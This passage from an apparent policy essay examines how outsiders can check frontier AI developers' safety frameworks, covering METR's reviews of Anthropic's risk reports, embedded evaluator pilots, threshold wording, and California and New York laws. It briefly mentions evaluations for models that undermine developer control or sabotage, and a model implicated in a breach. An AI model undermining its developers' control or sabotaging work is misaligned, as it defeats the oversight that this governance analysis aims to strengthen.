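In the policy's second kind of review, reviewers get a private version of the risk report, redacted only where the law prohibits sharing something or where sharing it would endanger Anthropic's legal rights. They publish their opinion of the evidence and reasoning, and comment on whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything important to a disagreement. They can't reveal confidential information, but they can criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review.

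Anthropic has to arrange a full review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and if the public report leaves out so much that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. If the company underestimated its model, it could therefore skip the review that might have revealed the mistake. As a partial safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review at any time.

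METR has gone ahead with reviews even though Anthropic's public position was that it had not reached a factor of two. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but had no independent way to check for omissions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions during that process.

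For the section on automated research, METR also had extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR did a calculation that public readers couldn't have done, because it used figures from the private report. Brinsa recounts that METR found one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

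METR's broader investigation took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The team estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

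A threshold of two falls well inside those ranges, so two honest teams with the same private data could easily disagree about whether Anthropic had reached it. More access might not resolve the disagreement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

METR mostly analysed data that Anthropic had already collected. This kind of review can expose arithmetic mistakes or overconfident conclusions, but METR would have needed to rerun the tests to be sure of catching any benchmark scores that Anthropic had recorded incorrectly.

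### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised "ongoing, employee-like access", partly so that evaluators could check that the company kept its safety commitments. A week later, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions, which the table compares with the terms of two real arrangements. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of the first, in which the non-profit research lab will spend six weeks from early December examining how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour.

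| What the Forum asks for | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators, with editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings | Editorial control and no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff | No payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models |
| Several organisations with different expertise | One of four in OpenAI's pilot | Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture |
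| Openness about methods, access and terms, with redactions only for critical interests | Will report which requests OpenAI refused; can't publish results on internal-only models | Can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depend on them |
| Protection from retaliation | Can take disputes to executives and a board committee | Anthropic can't veto its conclusions |
| The same access as senior staff who do similar work | Select evaluations and a handful of models | "Employee-like" access |

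Neither arrangement fully meets the third condition. The Forum would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI can request redactions of any "non-public information", and Anthropic had the right to redact any such information from METR's assessment. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so the companies could remove nearly all the evidence under these terms.

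The rule on internal-only models is a serious limit too. The most capable model in the Hugging Face breach was one OpenAI hadn't released. If Transluce found a similar problem in an unreleased model, it could tell the board's safety committee, which receives the full findings, but it couldn't tell the public.

OpenAI published its own principles for assessors in September. Constantin reports that the company wants assessors to challenge its assumptions, look for risks it has missed and assess its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing a risk adequately. Assessors would check the evidence for each safety case and whether staff had followed its conditions. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. A delay is sensible when a report describes a working attack, but less so when it finds that a manager ignored a warning.

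In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics noted that the pilot was much narrower than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

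Apollo's part is larger, with six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for models undermining their developers' control during training, testing and internal use, and that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. But a company that knows when the evaluators will leave can postpone whatever it doesn't want them to see. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further and recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

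### Can the public trust the reviewer?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't share everything publicly, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions". For most people, this means trusting the evaluator METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is competent and free to disagree.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a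 financial interest in the company or are relatives, partners or housemates of its employees, but it doesn't bar friends of employees.

Some of this criticism is weaker now than when Gyges wrote it in September, because METR has since published a disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold and told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would have done neither. But METR still can't stop a release, and Anthropic still chooses whether to invite it back. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

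Funding raises a similar problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Under pooled funding, the evaluator wouldn't lose its income for writing a harsh report.

Using several reviewers would also help. If two reviewers work independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a serious error, the chance that both miss it is 9 per cent. The benefit shrinks if they rely on the same faulty records or on explanations from the same friends.

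Even excellent reviewers can't fully replace a specific framework. They can tell the public whether Anthropic reached a sound conclusion, but another developer can't use METR's verdict to adopt Anthropic's method. A favourable review also doesn't show that anyone could have implemented the framework without asking Anthropic's staff.

Before interviewing anyone, reviewers could test this by trying to apply the unredacted framework and test instructions to a model and counting the questions only the staff could answer. They could then publish the number of questions and a general description of each. If Tarnwell's reviewer needed to ask only about two passwords, readers would have good reason to think the hidden instructions were complete.

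## Should criteria be fixed in advance or left to expert judgement?

A reviewer would have some questions that only Anthropic's staff could answer and that nobody there has answered in writing. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. It left this gap deliberately. If that was the right decision, the GovAI rubric calls for detail that developers shouldn't provide.

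Suppose Tarnwell's release is a week away, customers have already ordered $50 million of access, and the model breaks into 10 of the 20 practice networks. If Tarnwell has published a rule that 10 is too many, the head of testing only has to point to it. Otherwise, somebody has to persuade colleagues who want to launch that 10 is too many, and those colleagues can always argue that these particular networks were easy. Tarnwell would have chosen a fixed limit before anyone knew which verdict would lose it money. Customers could plan for the limit, and an outsider could check the verdict by comparing the model's result with it.

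But Tarnwell might have chosen the limit before it had seen any model break into anything, so the number could be badly wrong. The test would also stop being useful once models got into all 20 networks. And staff who know the limit is 10 may stop looking for better prompts when the model reaches nine, perhaps without realizing it.

Anthropic ran into the first of these problems early. Its 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the danger threshold. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy with ones it thought were better. On one reading, the policy required an amendment before Anthropic could make that change. Anyone who had followed the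 text exactly would have used the tasks that Anthropic considered worse.

### When does precision repay its cost?

Legal scholars have studied a similar choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three ways to keep unsafe pilots out of commercial aircraft. A regulator could ban everyone over 60, ban anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish long tables that combine age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other factors.

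Diver judged such rules by three qualities. A rule is transparent if everyone understands its words in the same way, accessible if it is easy to apply, and congruent if it covers the cases its author intended. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and lets unfit pilots of 50 fly. "Unreasonable risk" covers the right people in principle, although two examiners may disagree about who they are. The tables could be transparent and congruent, but they take a lot of work to apply.

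Tarnwell's "10 of 20" resembles the age limit, and OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" resembles the unreasonable-risk standard. Diver argues that a regulator usually has to give up some of one quality to get more of another, so the most precise text isn't necessarily the best.

*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) concentrates on when someone does the work of deciding what the law requires. Whoever writes a rule does that work beforehand, while a standard leaves much of it to the people who must obey the standard and the judges who apply it, and they may have to repeat the work for every case. A rule is therefore more likely to be worth the work of writing it when people will apply it often.

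To take an example with invented figures, Tarnwell might spend 2,000 hours researching and writing a numerical criterion, or 100 hours on a sentence about "dangerous help to attackers". Applying the numerical criterion to a new model takes 50 hours, while applying the sentence takes 250 because staff have to argue about what it means. The numerical criterion takes 1,900 more hours to write but saves 200 hours per model, so it saves time overall from the tenth model onward. If models outgrow the test after three releases, Tarnwell never recovers the extra time it spent writing the criterion.

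That calculation counts only Tarnwell's own time. If five outside teams also assess each model, every release involves six assessments, and the number saves as much time as it took to set by the second model. Tarnwell does all the work of writing the criterion while outsiders get most of the benefit, so a company that considers only its own time will tend to publish a vaguer criterion than would be best overall. Anthropic may be right that tests change too fast for fixed criteria to be worth writing, but that judgement should also count outsiders' time.

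### How Anthropic reworded its research threshold

Anthropic has several times rewritten its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains most of the changes, so an outsider can follow both the wording and the reasons.

| Version | What counted as reaching the threshold | What an outsider could have done |
|---|---|---|
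| 1.0 (September 2023) | No threshold for research; a related one for models that can copy themselves and adapt without help, with placeholder tasks | Run similar tasks, but not establish the sixfold buffer |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Significantly advancing AI development; no tests specified in advance | Choose tests and argue from the results |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress | Try the model on entry-level work, after finding out what that involves at Anthropic |
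| 3.0 (February 2026) | Able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Estimate the speed-up, after deciding what "progress" means |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or progress at double the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | Know fairly well what to measure, but need Anthropic's data to measure it |

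Outsiders lost the most in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, when Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough from the capability threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also replaced the threshold for self-copying models with a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing, because it had concluded that models at that level didn't need stronger safeguards.

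These are good reasons, and the last is a real case of a company setting a threshold too early and in the wrong place. But Anthropic was also loosening limits on itself. The new policy replaced the required sixfold buffer with "informal estimates" of how further progress would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic could have kept publishing the current tests in an annex and replaced them whenever it found better ones.

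In April 2026, Anthropic made the threshold more exact by specifying that "compress two years into one" means AI progress doubles in speed. The phrase could also have meant that researchers become twice as productive. Version 3.4 gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the normal pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. At 1.9 times the normal pace, it would grow about 65-fold (9^1.9).

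An outsider would therefore have to tell a 65-fold improvement from an 81-fold one, and then judge whether AI could plausibly have caused much of the difference. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and most of the figures are internal. In Diver's terms, the definition has become more transparent but not more accessible.

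In July, Anthropic settled another ambiguity. If progress would have slowed to half its usual speed but AI tools prevented the slowdown, AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened. Anthropic would not count this as reaching the threshold, because it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It needed three wordings in under five months, which is some evidence that people can't define such thresholds well in advance. But critics and colleagues could find the flaws only because Anthropic had published a precise definition.

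### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophes without adequate protection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that a footnote qualified this. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global disaster. The second let it do so if a competitor would soon pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. So even under the old policy, an outsider couldn't tell whether Anthropic had to pause without knowing what its competitors were doing.

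In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It would maintain its existing protections and publish risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are explicitly not hard commitments. The more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry.

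The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving models that reach the research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make "a strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

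Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the policy has no rule for when Anthropic lacks a significant lead and a strong competitor has worse safety measures. He considers this the most likely situation. He also objects that the policy doesn't require anything to happen before Anthropic releases a model. He writes of the strong arguments Anthropic has to make, "They decide what is a good argument."

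Anthropic's main reason for the change is that risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old policy put pressure on the people assessing risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop for years, so everyone had a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

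Karnofsky also describes a wide gap between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite running a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused when the evidence was this unclear would probably persuade few others to join it.

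Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, initially disliked Anthropic's update but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the footnote to avoid it, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, though they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. Mowshowitz thinks the original purpose was to make Anthropic act even when this was expensive, or at least admit that it hadn't. He argues that a company that only has to convince itself can always do so when enough is at stake.

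Anthropic could have dropped the pause without loosening the threshold, although both sides tend to treat them as a package. The argument about competitors is a reason not to promise a particular response, but it doesn't justify leaving open how anyone would tell that a model had become dangerous. If anything, a fixed criterion becomes easier to accept once crossing it no longer means stopping work for years, because staff have less reason to avoid finding that a model has crossed it. Only the argument about immature science counts against fixing the criterion itself.

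Under the new arrangement, Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, as the policy has stated explicitly since version 3.1. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Outside the two situations above, Anthropic's policy relies on the company's willingness. An outsider could learn from the policy that Anthropic may delay a model, but could not predict when it would or for how long.

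Outsiders can check some of the Roadmap more easily. One goal was for Anthropic to find ways around its own biological and chemical filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal has an exact date, but the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which again leaves Anthropic to judge.

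### Verdicts after the tests ran out

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. According to its system card, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the results to rule anything out. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold mainly because of a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought that better tools and agent software could make the model a replacement for such a researcher within three months.

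That was the count after follow-up. At first, five of the 16 answered that a replacement was likely within that time or already possible. Some of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic followed up with them. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

Asking people to clarify a confusing answer is reasonable, but if Anthropic asked only those who had said yes, any mistakes among the 11 who had said no went uncorrected. If the rule had been that the threshold was reached when a quarter of the staff thought so, the follow-up would have reversed the result.

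Anthropic acknowledged that concluding the model had not crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. This made the conclusion matter less, which was a sensible response to the uncertainty.

Outside evaluators have had the same difficulty. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on its abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to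 measure. METR could write harder tasks, but it would have to keep doing so as models improved.

Expert opinion also matters in biology. Anthropic's second biological threshold covers models that can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reported that the model did not reach this threshold, a judgement the company held "with some uncertainty". According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had participants use Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific projects and had experts grade the resulting reports.

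The results were mixed. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still showed pervasive failures of judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that the model was below the threshold, but he calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and wants to know what higher number would have changed the verdict. Another team with the same three figures couldn't tell which mattered most.

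Anthropic's verdicts on AI research became even harder to follow in November. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic stated that the model hadn't met the research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a filing for investors that the threshold had been met, based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

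One good reason to count expectations is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research has happened. Anthropic admitted in the same filing that it had previously identified an acceleration only afterwards. But an outsider can't repeat a forecast without the forecaster's evidence. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and that Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, among other things, from METR's assessment.

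The November finding is also weak evidence for Karnofsky's view that lighter consequences make admissions easier. Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so no longer required it to stop. However, it did so in a document where companies have legal reasons to warn investors about risks, so the softer policy may not be the explanation.

### What the staff know but haven't written down

The 16 employees had worked with the model, and some of what they learned would be hard to put into a test procedure. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied this kind of knowledge among physicists trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None of the people he spoke to had built a working laser from published articles alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, often through visits and telephone calls.

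Some of the missing information was secret. One physicist told Collins that he always told the truth but not the whole truth. The rest was tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully or without realising it matters. A longer article would have helped with the secrets but not necessarily with the tacit knowledge.

If building a laser required personal contact, it may be too much to expect an outsider to carry out a whole safety framework from its text. A few weeks beside the people who run the tests might teach a new team more than another hundred pages. But a physicist who misunderstood the instructions soon found out because the laser produced no beam, whereas a team that wrongly concludes a model is safe may get no sign of its mistake until somebody misuses the model.

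That makes learning from the original staff riskier here than in physics. Suppose Tarnwell's testers wrongly believe that models which ask for hints are never dangerous. An outsider who trains with them may pick up that belief and agree with all their verdicts, which would look like successful replication. Written reasons are useful partly because people who haven't absorbed a team's habits can read them and object.

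### Judgement that outsiders can check

A developer that can't fix a score in advance could still publish the evidence, the exact question it asked the experts, how they voted and why some of them disagreed. Anthropic has done parts of this. It released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with an internal review and an independent one by METR. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument into eight numbered claims, so a critic can say which one is wrong. One of the claims is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

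Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. After seeing additional non-public material, METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Readers of both documents knew that the conclusion was contested, which they couldn't have learned from the conclusion alone.

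Votes are informative too, but a small survey proves less than it seems to. If one in ten comparable employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 19 per cent of the time. Colleagues also share information and interests, so 16 of them provide less evidence than 16 strangers would. The public can criticise the count because Anthropic disclosed the five original answers.

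Other verdicts come with less detail. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the research threshold by July. Zinner reports only that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. "Most" could mean seven out of 12 or 11 out of 12. A count, with each person's probability, would show how close the call was.

Publishing all this afterwards lets outsiders check a judgement, but to help them predict one, the developer has to fix the procedure in advance, even if it leaves the tests open. Tarnwell could promise to show all its evidence to 12 experts, six from outside the company, and ask each one separately whether the model could get a small gang into a water company's pump controls. It would apply the safeguards if three or more said yes. Tarnwell could replace its tests every month without changing that promise, and another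 team could recruit its own panel and follow the same steps.

Panels, like tests, are unreliable near the threshold. Suppose Tarnwell picks its 12 panellists at random from a large pool of qualified people. If 10 per cent of the pool would say yes, the panel triggers the safeguards about 11 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent would say yes, it triggers them about 92 per cent of the time. But if 25 per cent would say yes, two separate panels reach opposite verdicts nearly half the time. Tarnwell would need a larger panel, or a rule that a close vote counts as yes.

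Commercial pressure can also influence the panel's votes, since every member knows that three votes will delay the launch. Secret ballots and outside members whose pay doesn't depend on the result would help. Anthropic could use a similar procedure for its research threshold and publish the question, how many people thought the pace would double, and the range of their estimates. A competitor would learn very little from those figures about training a better model.

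## How much detail do laws require?

If Tarnwell were large enough, California could fine it for breaking a published promise to follow its experts' vote. SB 53, a state law in effect since January 2026, requires the biggest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and Illinois won't require frameworks until 2028.

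### What California requires

SB 53's framework rules apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

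The company has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. Tarnwell could write that it sets thresholds by consulting experts and assesses them with a range of tests. That describes an approach, and the law doesn't clearly require Tarnwell to add the number of networks, the number of attempts or the pass mark. In their findings at the start of the law, legislators complained that not all developers' reporting was consistent and sufficient, and called for "standardized, and objective reporting", but they didn't include a standard format for frameworks.

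California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the companies and models it covers. In doing so, it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify which ones are covered. No one is required to consider the same question for a framework's thresholds.

When a company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A summary can easily leave out the prompts, the token budget and what happened to runs that crashed. Assessments of internal use are even harder for the public to see, because companies send summaries of them to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased,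 so the public would have learned little about it from these documents beforehand.

Under SB 53, companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't expressly entitle California's Attorney General to read it on request, although a court could presumably order a company to hand it over.

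### A vaguer framework is harder to break

A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives the company a reason to keep its promises, but also to make fewer verifiable ones.

Suppose Tarnwell's framework contains 40 promises definite enough to break, and staff have a 2 per cent chance of breaking each one in a given year. Tarnwell then has a 55 per cent chance of breaking at least one that year. If it adds "where appropriate" to 35 of them, only five are still definite, and the chance falls to about 10 per cent even though its safety work hasn't changed.

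The $1 million fine itself is a fairly weak motive, since it is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company the framework rules cover. An investigation, or a headline about breaking an AI safety law, would probably worry executives more. An ambiguous framework helps protect a company from those too. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about a company's compliance, but makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can more easily defend a convenient reading of its framework if the text supports two readings, as OpenAI argued its own did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

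No provision sets a minimum level of detail, but some discourage vagueness. Failing to publish a "compliant document" is also a violation, so Tarnwell couldn't leave out thresholds entirely. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, which should protect a company with precise deadlines from a large fine for finishing a test three days late. Courts must also interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, so a judge could reject a description that contains almost no information.

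A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should discourage quiet loosening, but SB 53 doesn't seem to forbid a company from releasing a model under a looser limit before publishing that limit. If Tarnwell's model got into 11 networks, the company could raise its limit from 10 to 15, release the model the next day, and publish the new limit four weeks later. The summary that Tarnwell published with the model would still have to cover the test results, so an alert reader might notice that the model had exceeded the published limit.

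Frameworks haven't consistently become clearer since the law took effect. xAI removed its two numerical limits in June 2026, and the governance framework that OpenAI wrote partly for California repeats undefined terms from its older one. A legal duty to publish a framework therefore isn't enough to make it specific. Neither company was necessarily worried about fines, and xAI had other good reasons to drop a poor measure of honesty.

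California could still require more detail. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, examines how to put SB 53 and similar laws into practice. It lists "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among California's initial design choices, and predicts that these choices will influence how the state manages AI risk for years. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the study may well have readers there.

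However, the office has little formal power to settle the matter. SB 53 lets it adopt regulations about which federal incident-reporting rules can stand in for California's, but not about what a framework must contain. The Attorney General, the only person who can sue for these penalties, may have more influence. By publicly explaining what counts as a compliant description, the Attorney General would give companies a reason to write more, even if the explanation didn't bind a court.

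### The replication rule that disappeared

California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

SB 1047 would have required a "safety and security protocol", its name for a framework. The version in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required companies to state the protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for "the developer or a third party to readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. Companies would also have had to describe in detail when they would shut a model down completely.

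A separate duty came even closer to the GovAI rubric. AGORA's text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required a company to record its tests and their results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep those records for as long as the model was available, plus five years.

This wording required companies to keep the records but not to publish them. An independent auditor would have had access to unredacted material each year, but a university team reading the public protocol might have been unable to repeat a single test. The duty also covered the testing procedure but not the reasoning that leads from a score to a verdict. Tarnwell could have complied by keeping a perfect record of its 20 networks without explaining why the limit was 10.

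New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began with nearly the same language. An early print from the New York State Senate contains the third-party compliance test, the duty to keep records that allow replication, and a yearly independent audit. The National Law Review's summary of the bill lists the replication duty, and DLA Piper (2025) still described the compliance test in December 2025, the month Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act.

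Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her complaint that companies couldn't tell what the law required of them is much the same as the one outsiders have about frameworks. But the amendments she signed in March 2026 fixed this by bringing the act into line with California's, and removed the replication duty.

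The table shows how the wording changed.

| Law | How specific the framework must be | What the company must record or publish about its tests |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Enough for a third party to check compliance | Records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure |
| RAISE Act before amendment | Enough for a third party to check compliance | Records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure |
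| SB 53 (in effect) | Describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Published summaries of assessments and results |
| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten subjects | Published summaries of assessments and results |

The framework requirements in the last two laws differ mainly in the words "in detail." The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) otherwise follows California's list of subjects almost word for word. Companies could disagree about whether a paragraph on thresholds is detailed, but a company would find it hard to argue that a single sentence is.

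New York also has a regulator that could clarify the law's wording. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department could, for instance, require companies to set a pass mark for every threshold or explain why they can't. However, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of the original figures, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

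A demanding rule in New York could affect the frameworks people read everywhere, because a company is unlikely to want a separate one for each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at another law firm, instead calls state AI laws an emerging patchwork. The first description seems more accurate for frameworks, at least while the three states' laws are this similar.

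### Europe tells the regulator more than the public

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets a stricter standard for tests than SB 53. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter commits signatories to making their evaluations reproducible as well as valid.

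They also have to define and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, they normally have to set measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. When a company releases a model, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report has to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin, and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found nothing so concrete in the three company reports they scored in 2025.

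Companies don't have to make most of this detail public. They give the AI Office the unredacted framework, but they have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office might therefore be able to repeat an evaluation when a university cannot.

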